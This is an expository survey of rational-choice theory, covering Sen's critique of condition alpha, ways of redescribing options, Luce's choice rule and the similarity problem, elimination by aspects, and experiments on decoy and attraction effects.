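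Baccelli thinks the man who fasts is really choosing between menus. The man would pick a situation with plenty of food over one with little, and would still reject the one with little if other situations were added. Those choices satisfy condition alpha. On this account, he consistently prefers deciding for himself, and the reversal appears only when an observer records what he eats rather than which menu he chooses.

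Luce and Raiffa gave a similar case in the book that introduced the diner. An arbitrator divides benefits between two parties and considers how far each will fall short of the most it could have had. Suppose there are ten points to divide and the arbitrator awards five each, leaving both parties five short. Now suppose that the first party cannot get more than five. This rules out only agreements that the arbitrator had not chosen, and the even split is still possible, but it would now give the first party its maximum and leave the second five short. An arbitrator who wants to equalize the shortfalls would instead award 2.5 to the first party and 7.5 to the second, leaving both 2.5 short.

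### Sen's thesis

Sen was criticising an ambition in economics that Baccelli traces to Paul Samuelson and Ian Little. In 1938 Samuelson wanted a theory of behaviour free of any trace of utility, and in 1949 Little hoped to explain behaviour by referring only to behaviour. If they were right, an economist could judge whether a person is rational from a list of choices alone. Sen calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

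The guest's choices violate condition alpha, but as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, they seem perfectly sensible to anyone who knows that he cares about manners as well as cake. A list of his choices does not contain that fact. Starting from preferences instead of choices would not avoid the problem, because an economist would still have to decide what the preferences are about before asking whether they are consistent.

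Baccelli finds two claims in Sen's article. The first is that every formal condition on choice has reasonable exceptions. The second is that such a condition is binding only under some assumption about what the person prefers. The second could be true even if the first is false, since condition alpha might have no exceptions once the right assumptions are in place. Baccelli accepts the second claim but doubts the first.

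Sen also distinguishes between two ways of describing an outcome. A culmination outcome is only what the person ends up with, such as an apple. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process of choosing it. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) illustrates the difference with a dinner guest, Mike, who takes an apple when there are two on the plate but leaves it when there is only one. He accepts the last apple if the host hands it to him, but refuses it if a drunk guest does so while shouting about good manners.

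All three situations with one apple offer the same menu, an apple or nothing, when the options are described by their culmination outcomes. Mike takes the apple in one situation and nothing in the other two, so no choice function on these outcomes can represent his choices. Adding what else was on the plate to the description wouldn't help, because the plate is the same each time. Only a comprehensive description, which includes who offered the apple and how, distinguishes the three situations.

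### Describing the options more fully

Defenders of condition alpha reply that Sen's description of the options is incomplete. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that a description should include every feature the person needs to apply their decision rule. The guest's rule refers to the largest slice, so "the medium slice, which is the largest" and "the medium slice, with a larger one beside it" are different options. The guest took the second from the larger plate, and it is not on the smaller plate. He has therefore not rejected anything that he took from the larger plate, so his choices do not violate condition alpha.

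Neumann would keep the norm itself out of the description of an option. The description could include the fact that a slice is the largest on the plate, but not the judgement that the person who takes it is greedy. He concedes that the consistency he defends is less aggressive than the usual kind, but thinks it is clearer and more resilient.

This reply is risky because it can explain away any pattern of choices. Rubinstein points out in his lecture notes that if an option is a pair (a, A), meaning a dish a chosen from a menu A, then every choice function fits some ranking. The ranking only has to place the pair chosen from each menu above the other pairs from that menu. These requirements never conflict, because a pair that belongs to one menu cannot appear on another. Even the choices of someone who ordered at random would fit a ranking. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that a violation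 becomes "a logical impossibility".

Sen saw this too, and had written x/S for choosing x from the set S, but he did not think describing choices this way rescued condition alpha. In a passage Jullien quotes, he calls definitions that change with the menu "quite hopeless" as a basis for comparing choices across menus.

### How much to put into a description

The defender of condition alpha therefore needs a rule for when two descriptions count as different options. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because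 staying at home would then be cowardly. This gives him a reason to treat staying at home when he could have visited Rome as a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and once he does, his preferences are no longer circular.

Broome's rule allows some reversals but not Morgenbesser's, because the presence of ice cream gives him no reason to see apple pie differently. However, applying the rule requires a view about which preferences are rational, and condition alpha was supposed to help decide that.

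Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura tried to handle norms without changing the options. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain, they assume that a norm forbids certain options on each menu. An economist first removes the forbidden options and then tests the choices from what remains. If the norm forbids the largest slice, the plate of three becomes {S, M} and the guest takes M, while the plate of two becomes {S} and he takes S. In both cases he takes the largest slice he is allowed.

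The method works only for people who never break the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one in five years might take the last mango at a party but leave the last pear. The method also fits the arbitrator's case less well, because concern about disappointment does not forbid any particular agreement.

Their own framework is more general. For each option, the economist specifies which menus are equivalent, meaning that the difference between them is irrelevant to choosing that option. The option counts as the same across equivalent menus and as different otherwise. The interesting cases lie between two extremes. If all menus are equivalent, the result is the standard theory. If no two are, every choice function passes, as in Rubinstein's construction.

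If the only feature of the menu that matters to the guest is whether a slice is the largest on the plate, a single ranking explains all his choices. It puts slices that are not the largest above slices that are, and ranks those that are not the largest from biggest to smallest. But the theory still forbids some behaviour. Suppose four slices are numbered from 1, the smallest, to 4. Someone who takes slice 1 from {1, 2, 3} and slice 2 from {1, 2, 4} has contradicted himself, because neither slice is the largest on either plate, so they are the same two options both times. Condition alpha alone would not reveal this, because neither plate is part of the other. After such a re-description, the economist has to check directly whether a single ranking fits all the choices.

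Bossert and Suzumura think that results like theirs allow Sen's criticism and the standard theory to coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right. An economist who knows nothing about the guest's manners has no grounds for treating the medium slice as two options, so would have to call him inconsistent. Every repair uses information about the person's aims, which Sen said was necessary.

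The same problem affects condition alpha as a prediction about behaviour. When a person violates it, either their choices are incoherent or the economist's description of the options leaves out something they care about. The economist cannot tell which from the choices alone. Since there is no end to the things a person might care about, Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an economist can judge someone incoherent only by assuming that the description of the options is complete.

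### Counting the rankings

Another response, already applied to the diner, is to keep the options as they are and allow the person more than one ranking. Kalai and colleagues propose measuring how well this kind of explanation fits by the smallest number of rankings that can account for the choices. The table shows what their results imply for 10,000 options.

| Way of choosing | Rankings needed for N options | With 10,000 options |
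|---|---|---|
| The diner's rule, with one ranking if frog legs are on the menu and another if not | 2 | 2 |
| The best candidate from whichever of J academic fields has the most applicants | J | 20, if there are 20 fields |
| The second best | log₂ N, rounded up | 14 |
| The median, on menus with an odd number of options | more than N − 6√N, at most N − √N + 1 | 9,401 to 9,901 |
| Almost any choice function, when N is large | N − 1 | 9,999 |

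The cake example shows why choosing the second best requires so few rankings. With four slices, two rankings are enough, listed here from best to worst: 3, 4, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 4, 3. If slices 3 and 4 are both on the plate, or both absent, the first ranking gives the guest's choice. If only one of them is there with at least one smaller slice, the second ranking does. Each doubling of the number of slices adds one more ranking.

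A low count shows that the choices have structure, but not what the structure is. Nobody would guess from the two rankings of slices that the guest is being polite, because neither ranking has anything to do with appetite or manners. Choosing the median is as simple a rule as choosing the second best, but explaining it takes thousands of rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a voter who picks the median candidate is balancing two opposed aims on every menu. Their method cannot represent a balance, because it explains each choice by a single ranking.

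The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices also doesn't always match the number of motives. One donor makes the most generous gift on offer unless it exceeds $20, in which case he gives as little as he can. Asked to choose between $0 and $10, he gives $10. If $50 is also an option, he gives nothing, because the most generous gift is now over $20. His choices violate condition alpha, and explaining them takes two rankings, one for generosity and one for self-interest. A second donor supports the most effective charity available if it is effective enough, and otherwise the one he likes best. He also has two motives, but a single ranking explains his choices. It lists the charities that are effective enough first, in order of effectiveness, and then the rest in order of how much he likes them.

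Kalai and colleagues accept most of this. They agree with Sen that an economist who knows the guest worries about seeming greedy should add that concern to the description of the options, however few rankings are needed to explain the choices. They recommend counting rankings when only the choices are known.

### Wanting an option because it has gone

The newspaper reader objects to having his options removed, a response psychologists call reactance. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin (2025) built a model of choice around it in *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit*. Their main example is Miami-Dade County's phosphate detergent ban, which Michael Mazis and colleagues studied in 1972. Some consumers who had not previously preferred phosphate detergent began buying it in neighbouring counties and smuggling it home, at extra cost.

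Let x be phosphate detergent from a neighbouring county, y the same product in Miami, and z a phosphate-free detergent in Miami. Before Miami banned phosphate detergent, these consumers chose z from {x, y, z}. After the ban, they chose x from {x, z}, which violates condition alpha.

In the model, options fall into types and the consumer has two rankings. She uses the first, which reflects ordinary satisfaction, to find the best available option of each type. She then uses the second, which includes her reaction to restrictions, to choose among these. The phosphate detergents x and y are one type, and z is another. The first ranking puts y above x because y saves her a drive. The second puts x above z and z above y. When all three are available, she chooses between y and z and takes z. After the ban removes y, she chooses between x and z and takes x.

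In a more specific version of the model, mild restrictions cause no reaction. Beyond some threshold, the consumer wants the best remaining option of a type more as it gets worse, until it becomes so bad that her interest falls again. If a ban means she has to go to the next street to buy a product, she might not react. If she has to go to the next county, she might make the trip in defiance, but she might give up if she has to go to another state. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin note that this fits two psychological theories: Jack Brehm's, that people choose a restricted option to restore a freedom they feel they have lost, and Timothy Brock's, that people value a product more when it is harder to get.

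Unlike a description that includes the whole menu, this model rules out many patterns of choice. For example, a person who takes the same option from each of two menus must also take it from the combined menu. The polite guest fails this test because he takes the small slice from {S, M} and from {S, L}, but the medium one from {S, M, L}. The diner also fails it if he prefers chicken to frog legs. The newspaper reader can pass, but only if reading nothing and reading the dissident paper count as the same type, perhaps because both refuse the official line.

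The model also predicts that a consumer who reacts to the ban will choose in a circle when offered two detergents at a time, taking x over z, z over y, and y over x. Another possible explanation for the reversal is that y makes z more attractive while y is available, as a decoy does for its target. Efe Ok and colleagues published a model of that kind in 2015, and it does not allow such circles. The same consumers' choices from each of the three pairs could therefore be evidence against one explanation or the other.

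The Miami evidence is inconclusive. Mazis and colleagues also found that people in Miami were more likely than people in Tampa, where there was no ban, to praise how well phosphate detergents worked. Reactance could produce that opinion, but people could also have inferred, as the diner does, that a product strong enough to ban must clean well. An experiment by Sharon Brehm and Marsha Weinraub (1977) leaves less room for such inferences, since it tested whether two-year-olds were more drawn to a toy when it stood behind a barrier, and varied the barrier's height. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin cite it to show that reactance can occur without a government and even if the option was never freely available.

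## Similar options that divide each other's support

A third option can also reverse the ranking of two others by resembling one of them. Similar options appeal to the same people, so they take choices from each other and very few from a dissimilar rival. This effect was one of the first objections to Luce's model, in which each option has a fixed weight and people choose it in proportion to that weight.

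Economists call the model the multinomial logit, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (2024) describes it as extensively used in economics and other fields. For ten products, just nine relative weights determine the shares on all 1,013 menus of two or more products. A firm could therefore use today's sales to predict what customers would buy if it added or dropped a product, but the prediction goes wrong when some of the products are alike.

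### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, so the car and the bus have equal weights in Luce's model. The city then adds a blue bus with the same route, fare and timetable. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the blue bus gets the same weight and, under the model, she would choose each option a third of the time. With buses in nine colours, she would drive only 10% of the time. A more sensible prediction for the two-bus case is that she would still drive about half the time and take each bus about a quarter of the time.

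Changing the weights would not help, because they have to be equal for her to be equally likely to choose either option from each of the three pairs.

The mistake is easier to see when an option is removed rather than added. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) builds on Luce's observation that his rule has the same form as conditional probability. The rule predicts choices after an option is removed by taking the shares on the full menu and conditioning on the person not having chosen that option. If the commuter drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time, the rule predicts that without the blue bus she will drive 2/3 of the time and take the red bus 1/3 of the time. That would mean she drives on two-thirds of the days when she would have taken the blue bus, even though the red bus goes the same way.

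The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. *Debreu's choice model* illustrates it with a car and two buses, an example from a 1974 paper by the economist Daniel McFadden. Debreu himself used three recordings, one of a Debussy quartet and two of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener picks the Debussy 60% of the time against either Beethoven and has no preference between the conductors. The weights are then 3, 2 and 2, so when all three are available he picks the Debussy only 43% of the time. Under the model, adding a second recording of the same symphony therefore makes someone who usually prefers the Debussy choose Beethoven most of the time.

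Splitting support can also reverse a ranking, as in the Florida election. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives an example in which a traveller choosing between a train and any one of three buses takes the bus 60% of the time. When all three buses run, she takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. She now takes the train twice as often as any one bus, although she is no more likely to take it than before.

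A different formula would not solve the problem if it still gave each option a single value. The statistician L. J. Savage showed this with a pony, a bicycle, and an otherwise identical bicycle with small improvements such as a speedometer. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose the pony or the plain bicycle. If choices depend only on one value per option, those two must have the same value. The better bicycle should then beat the pony as often as it beats the plain bicycle, which is practically always. But adding a speedometer is unlikely to make someone who was torn between a bicycle and a pony choose the bicycle nearly every time. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* (Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues) calls the assumption that fails here simple scalability. It is weaker than the constant-ratio rule, so Savage's example counts against many models besides Luce's.

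### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a model that takes account of what options have in common. It treats each option as a collection of features, or aspects, and gives a weight to each aspect instead of to the option as a whole. The person chooses as follows:

1. She picks one aspect from those that the remaining options have, with probability proportional to its weight.
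2. She drops every option that lacks it.
3. She repeats this until one option is left.

An aspect that all the remaining options share eliminates nothing, so it can be ignored.

Suppose the aspects of the car have a total weight of 10. Each bus also has a total weight of 10, with 9 for things that both buses offer, such as not having to park, and 1 for its colour. If only one bus is available, the commuter drives with probability 10/20. If both are available, the weights add up to 10 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 21. She picks an aspect of the car with probability 10/21 and drives, or picks red or blue with probability 1/21 each and takes that bus. With probability 9/21 she picks something the buses share, which rules out the car, and she then chooses between the buses by colour, with equal probability. Each bus therefore has a probability of 1/21 + 4.5/21, or about 26%.

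| Weight the buses share, out of 10 | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| nearly 10 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The first row is Luce's prediction, which elimination by aspects reproduces when no two options share an aspect. The procedure is also easy to use, since the person never has to weigh one aspect against another. But it can discard a good option for a trivial reason. One time in 21, the commuter starts with the colour red and immediately rules out the car.

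Tversky's general prediction is the similarity effect. Let x and y be similar, let z be different from both, and let T be the menu of all three. Adding y should reduce x's share of the choices between x and z:

p(x, {x, z}) > p(x, T) / (p(x, T) + p(z, T)).

The same should hold with x and y swapped. In the example with a shared weight of 9, the red bus's share of the choices between it and the car falls from 50% to about 35%.

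Tversky tested this on individuals who each made the same kinds of choice many times, which avoids the problem with pooled data. They judged which of several squares contained the most dots, picked the most promising college applicant from scores for intelligence and motivation, and chose between gambles. Their choices fit the constant-ratio rule for the dots, but with applicants and gambles they tended to choose the dissimilar option more often than the rule allows. Tversky also cited five earlier experimental papers that had found violations of simple scalability.

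As Davis-Stober and colleagues point out, much of Tversky's evidence supports only one of the two inequalities at a time. For instance, adding y hurt x, but adding x did not hurt y. Elimination by aspects can produce this pattern if one of the similar options is better than the other. Suppose the pony has a weight of 10, the aspects that both bicycles share have a total weight of 10, and the speedometer has a weight of 1. Adding the better bicycle to the pony and the plain one reduces the plain bicycle's chance of being chosen from 50% to zero, because the speedometer always decides between the two bicycles. Adding the plain bicycle to the pony and the better one changes nothing. Results in the opposite direction are harder to explain, and the direction of the effect can depend on how the options are arranged on a screen.

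### Why similarity fits fixed rankings

The similarity effect breaks the constant-ratio rule but does little to undermine the idea that people choose by ranking their options. In the bus example, the odds of choosing the car over the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1 when the blue bus is added. A random utility model can produce this if the commuter ranks the car first on half of all days, the red bus first and the blue bus second on a quarter, and the blue bus first and the red bus second on the remaining quarter. When only one bus runs, she takes it on all the days she prefers a bus to the car. Like every random utility model, this one satisfies regularity.

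Elimination by aspects always works this way, even though it doesn't look like maximising. Suppose the commuter lists all the aspects in advance, picking each next one from those left with probability proportional to its weight. She then ranks options with the first aspect above those without it, uses the second aspect to break ties, and so on. Choosing the top-ranked option from any menu gives the same probabilities as eliminating options step by step. She makes the list without looking at the menu, so the distribution of rankings is the same for every menu. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, derived the model in a related way, by giving each aspect its own random utility.

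The evidence against regularity is also much narrower than the evidence against the constant-ratio rule. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviewed how well people's choices obey several principles of consistency. According to Davis-Stober and colleagues, its only evidence against regularity comes from asymmetrically dominated decoys. In 2020, McCausland and others tested random utility directly, using choices from pairs and larger menus, and found strong evidence against it for only four of 141 participants.

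### Models of demand

A transport planner who used Luce's model to forecast the effect of the blue bus would overestimate how many drivers would switch to it. The model predicts that the new bus will carry a third of all commuters and that half of its passengers will be former drivers. In fact, almost all of them would come from the red bus, and the roads would be about as busy as before.

The multinomial logit, a random utility model, gives each option a fixed utility plus a random part that is independent of the other options' random parts. This independence is unrealistic for two buses, because both become more attractive when the commuter's car is at the garage or she wants to read on the way to work. Economists therefore developed models in which the random parts of similar options are correlated.

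The probit model gives the random parts of the options' attractiveness normal distributions, which can have any pattern of correlation. If all three options are equally attractive on average and equally variable, and the random parts for the two buses have a correlation of 0.9, the commuter drives 45% of the time. The model is harder to use with larger menus, which usually require numerical calculation.

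The nested logit keeps a simple formula by sorting the options into groups, or nests. The commuter first chooses between the car and the buses, then between the buses. If each option has a weight of 1, a nest of n options has a weight of n^λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more similar options. With λ = 1, two buses have a combined weight of 2 and the probability of choosing the car is one third, as in Luce's model. With λ = 0.5, their weight is about 1.41 and the probability is 41%. As λ approaches 0, their weight approaches that of a single option and the probability approaches one half.

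*On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models* proves that nested logit and elimination by aspects are equivalent when the options form a tree, with groups inside larger groups. The equivalence fails when an option can belong to several overlapping groups.

### The attribute rule

An economist who uses a nested logit has to decide in advance how to group the options. Gul and colleagues wanted to infer the groups from people's choices. In their attribute rule, a person first picks an attribute from those present on the menu, with probability proportional to its value. She then picks one of the options that have that attribute, with probability proportional to how strongly each option has it. The process always ends after these two steps, unlike elimination by aspects.

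Values of 3 for the bus attribute and 2 for the train attribute reproduce the choices between a train and three buses. The bus attribute counts once however many buses there are, so the train always gets 2/5 of the choices. Luce's model would reduce that share to 2/11 when all three buses run.

Another example shows how the attribute rule differs from elimination by aspects. Airline R flies to two destinations, S only to the first and T only to the second. A traveller likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline. Offered R and S, she picks the second destination half the time and has to take R. Otherwise she picks the first and is equally likely to take either airline, so she chooses R with probability 3/4. The same is true when she is offered R and T. With all three airlines available, R gets 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Under Luce's model, R would get 3/5. If the destinations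 were the only aspects, elimination by aspects would have her choose R every time, because R offers everything the others do. Gul and colleagues note that no version of elimination by aspects comes close to matching the traveller's choices.

In Gul and colleagues' theory, two options are duplicates if exchanging one for the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else. A commuter who cares about colour may not treat a red bus and a blue bus as duplicates, even if they look alike to an economist. Gul and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently varied set of options, a person follows an attribute rule if her choices meet two conditions. First, adding a duplicate must not affect the odds among options that have nothing in common with it. Second, if she is more likely to choose A than B against one set of rivals, the same must hold against any other set, as long as none of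 the rivals shares an attribute with A or B. The variety requirement is demanding because every attribute needs several options that have it and no other attribute. Without such options, more than one set of attributes may explain the same choices.

Every attribute rule is also a random utility model, so it satisfies regularity and cannot produce an attraction effect. Gul and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule by allowing attributes to have negative values. Suppose a fine camera has quality worth 6 and a high price worth −1, and a basic camera has cheapness worth 5. Both total 5, so each is chosen half the time. Now add a third camera that has the same high price and one minor feature worth 0.6. The fine camera and the third camera split the −1 for high price, so the fine camera's share rises to 5.5/10.6, or 52%. The basic camera's share falls to 47%, and the third camera gets 1%.

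### What similarity predicts about a decoy

The attraction effect surprised researchers because the similarity effect points in the opposite direction. Take the flats from earlier, with X at (8, 4), Y at (4, 8) and the decoy D at (7, 3). D is much more similar to X than to Y, so by Tversky's hypothesis it should take more choices from X. At best, nobody chooses D and X's share stays the same. Savage's bicycles are an example. The plain bicycle is a dominated decoy for the one with the speedometer, and elimination by aspects predicts that adding it will leave the other shares unchanged.

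In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that a decoy like D could raise X's share of all choices. Y's share then has to fall, so X gains relative to Y. The similarity effect requires X to lose relative to Y, so the two effects cannot both occur on the same menu. Nested logit, probit and elimination by aspects had corrected Luce's treatment of near-copies but still ruled out any gain for X, so the researchers could not attribute the result to that treatment. A model that explains both effects, as several later ones try to do, has to predict when a new option will hurt the option it resembles and when it will help.

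## The dominated decoy and the attraction effect

In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had disconfirmed. Huber, Payne and Puto set out to find a violation. In their 1982 report, *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, they suggest why earlier tests had not found one. Luce had restricted his theory to menus without dominated options, and many later tests also left them out. The options added in those tests were therefore good enough to take many choices from the existing ones, which could hide any gain they gave an existing option. A dominated option takes almost no choices, so any gain it gives another option should show up in the shares.

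Exceptions to regularity were already easy to imagine. In an example from 1974, a woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and doesn't want one that a neighbour could also buy. If the shop puts out a second copy of one hat, she becomes more likely to buy the other. In another example, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu becomes willing to order it once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. Like the polite guest, these people follow rules that depend on what else is available. Huber and his co-authors wanted to show that regularity could fail for ordinary products, even when people followed no such rule.

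### The 1982 experiment

In one experiment, 153 business students chose among options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film, and television sets. Each option had two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A third beer cost $1.80 and was rated 40. It was lower in quality than the first beer at the same price, but cheaper than the second, so the first beer was the target and the third was the decoy.

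Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, and the decoy got 2%. In 109 cases a student switched between the target and the competitor. Students had chosen the target with the decoy present in 69 of these cases and the competitor in 40. Random changes of mind should have gone about equally in both directions. Huber and colleagues suspected that the effect was small because some students repeated their earlier answers.

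Comparing different groups of students avoided that problem. The target's average gain was then about nine percentage points, ranging from two for lotteries to 16 for televisions. The target's share was higher with the decoy than without it in 18 of 24 comparisons.

Only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so the individual results are noisy. One decoy raised a television's share by 37 points, and another lowered a restaurant's by nine. The averages are more reliable because each option was the target for some groups and the competitor for others. When the decoys favoured car A, 59% of students chose it on average, and when they favoured car B, 67% chose B. Under regularity, neither figure could exceed the car's share when only A and B were available, so together they could not exceed 100%. They add up to 126%, so at least one car gained from its decoys, whatever its share without them.

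### Range and frequency decoys

Huber and colleagues tried four positions for the decoy. The table shows them for the beers and for the flats from earlier, with X at (8, 4) as the target and Y at (4, 8) as the competitor.

| Type of decoy | Flat (size, location) | Beer (price, quality) | Target's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | (8, 3) | $1.80, 40 | 13 points |
| Extreme range | (8, 2) | $1.80, 30 | 13 points |
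| Frequency | (7, 4) | $2.20, 50 | 4 points |
| Range-frequency | (7, 3) | $2.20, 40 | 8 points |

A range decoy is as good as the target on the target's stronger attribute and worse on its weaker one. It extends the range of the weaker attribute, so location runs from 3 to 8 instead of 4 to 8. A frequency decoy equals the target on the weaker attribute and falls between the two original options on the stronger one, which adds another level of size. A range-frequency decoy both extends the range of location and adds a level of size.

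The names "range" and "frequency" come from the psychologist Allen Parducci's work on how people judge a value by comparing it with others. A given gap seems smaller within a wider range. X is four points behind Y on location, which is the whole range when only those two flats are available. The range decoy widens the range so that the gap is 80% of it, and the extreme decoy lowers that to 67%. If this caused the effect, the extreme decoy should have helped X more than the range decoy did, but both gave the target 13 points. A frequency decoy adds a level of size, which might also make X's lead on size seem larger, but the gain from these decoys was not statistically significant.

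Huber and colleagues noted that the decoys worked better the closer they were to the target relative to the competitor. They also suggested that range-frequency decoys worked less well than range decoys because people had to compare both attributes to see which option was better, and their data fit either idea.

Whether a decoy is asymmetrically dominated can depend on how people compare the options. Someone who looks at one attribute at a time sees that the decoy, the flat at (8, 3), is no better than X on either attribute but is larger than Y. But someone who adds the two scores gets 11 for the decoy and 12 for both X and Y, so the decoy loses to both by the same margin. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) makes this point about rectangles that people judge by area. Its experiments test for asymmetry by measuring how reliably people pick the target over the decoy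 and the competitor over the decoy.

### Contrast between trade-offs

A circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky thought that something similar happens when people trade one attribute for another, and in *Choice in Context* (1992) they call this trade-off contrast. For example, paying $200 for extra computer memory looks better to someone who has just seen the same amount priced at $400.

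They first tested the idea without a decoy. One group of students made three choices between computers in which extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte, while another group made three in which it cost 50 cents. Both groups then chose from the same two pairs, where it cost $2. Students who had seen the high price chose the computer with more memory 52% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had seen the low price.

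The students may have learned from the earlier choices what memory normally costs, in which case $2 really was a bargain for the first group. Simonson and Tversky therefore repeated the test with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or CDs. One participant would receive a gift they chose. In the final pairs, taking an extra coupon meant giving up $10. Among students who had earlier seen coupons at $5 each, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen them at $15. This result is harder to explain as learning, because the earlier choices gave students no reason to value a coupon differently.

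A dominated decoy is an extreme case of trade-off contrast. Choosing X over Y means giving up four points of location for four points of size, but choosing X over a flat at (7, 3) means giving up nothing. Range could explain some of the same results, since the earlier computers and gifts also differed in range. But Simonson and Tversky cite a 1983 experiment by Huber and Puto in which changing the rate of exchange shifted choices, while extending the range had no significant effect.

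Contrast should also matter when no option is clearly inferior. Simonson and Tversky offered 87-octane petrol at $1.01 a gallon, 93-octane at $1.21, and a 90-octane grade priced in between. When the middle grade cost $1.08, the first three points of octane cost seven cents and the next three cost 13, so it looked like good value. In a direct choice between the lower two grades, 61% of people took the middle one. With all three available, 71% of those who chose one of the lower two took the middle one. When the middle grade cost $1.14, its share, measured the same way, fell from 42% to 32%. These results do not significantly violate regularity. An aversion to extremes could also explain the rise, and the similarity effect could explain the fall.

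Two other experiments used real products with a clearly less attractive third option:

| Target and competitor | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Decoy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panasonic microwave or cheaper Emerson | 43% | 60% | 13% |
| Cross pen or $6 in cash | 36% | 46% | 2% |

In the microwave study, the decoy was a larger Panasonic at 10% off, while the other two ovens were 35% off. All participants had studied five ovens beforehand, including the decoy, so they learned nothing new about the market from seeing it among the options. In the pen study, the decoy was an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand, and one participant in ten received the cash or pen they had chosen. The pen result was only marginally significant, with about 110 people in each group.

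In another experiment, students inspected samples of paper towels and facial tissues. A good towel got 63% of the choices when the third option was a poor towel and 52% when it was a poor tissue. A good tissue got 28% with the poor towel and 42% with the poor tissue. The good towel's higher share and the good tissue's higher share add up to 105%, so they violate regularity by the same reasoning as for the cars, but the excess is small enough to be due to chance.

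### Dominance as a reason to choose

A decoy can also give an undecided shopper an argument for choosing the option that beats it. The argument that one beer tastes better than another at the same price holds however the listener weighs price against quality. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) predicted that this argument would matter more to people who had to defend their choices to others whose tastes they did not know.

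He randomly divided 372 marketing students into two conditions. He promised one group confidentiality and told the other that the class would evaluate their choices by name and might ask for a justification. Across both conditions, 31% of students chose a $1.90 beer over a better one at $2.80 when there was no decoy. The $1.90 beer's share was 43% when it dominated the decoy and 19% when the $2.80 beer did.

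In choices between two beers and between two cars, switching which option dominated the decoy changed an option's share by an average of about 24 percentage points in the confidential condition and 41 in the public one. The difference is large given that students in the public condition, despite the warning, rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 2.2 in the confidential condition. The decoys also worked in private, so the effect does not require an audience. Simonson suggests that people also want reasons that satisfy themselves.

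The $1.90 beer was an exception. When it was the target, 44% chose it in public and 42% in private, perhaps because students expected their classmates to think better of someone who bought the good beer. In a second study, 100 other students predicted how a class would react to particular choices. They expected the choice of a dominating option to attract less criticism and be easier to justify, and this result held after Simonson accounted for the option's attributes.

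He also recorded students thinking aloud and analysed 82 choices they made from menus with a decoy. They chose the target in 68 of these. In 27 of the 68, the student began by saying that one attribute mattered more. In the other 41, students used more words and more often said that the decision was hard. Only 39% of these 41 choices agreed with the student's earlier importance ratings, compared with more than 80% of the remaining choices.

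One student had rated distance much more important than variety when choosing a supermarket, and at first chose the nearest one. The student then noticed that one of the other two was closer and had more products than the third, and switched to it. This shows how a comparison with a decoy can change someone's mind. But no participant saw the menus without decoys, so the study cannot show how many of the 68 choices the decoys caused.

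Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, review studies that found a stronger attraction effect after a mentally tiring task and a weaker one after participants had consumed sugar, which was meant to help them think with more effort. If people choose the target because they look for reasons, we might expect the reverse, since tired people would be less able to think of reasons. The time-pressure experiment described earlier, however, found a weaker effect when people had less time. Simonson's results may not conflict with either finding, because he compared choices and not levels of effort. An undecided person is likely to talk for longer and to be easier for a decoy to sway, even if the talking does not cause the effect.

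In range and contrast explanations, a decoy changes how people see the attributes, while in Simonson's it changes how they decide. Castillo takes this division from Wedell and notes that experiments had not separated the two possibilities. Experiments had also rarely used real money. In a review that Castillo cites, only one of 52 marketing experiments, by John Doyle and colleagues in 1999, used real incentives.

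### Phantom decoys

Phantom decoys, which are visible but unavailable, are useful in experiments because no one can choose them instead of the target. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009), in *Impact of Decoy Dynamics on Consumer Choice*, give the examples of a hotel room that disappears before the customer can book it and software that a company never launches. Another example is a candidate who drops out before an election.

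Suppose a flat-hunter sees a flat at (9, 5), which beats X on both attributes, and then learns that someone has taken it. Contrast with that flat should make X look worse, and the flat-hunter can't justify choosing X by saying that it beats the missing flat.

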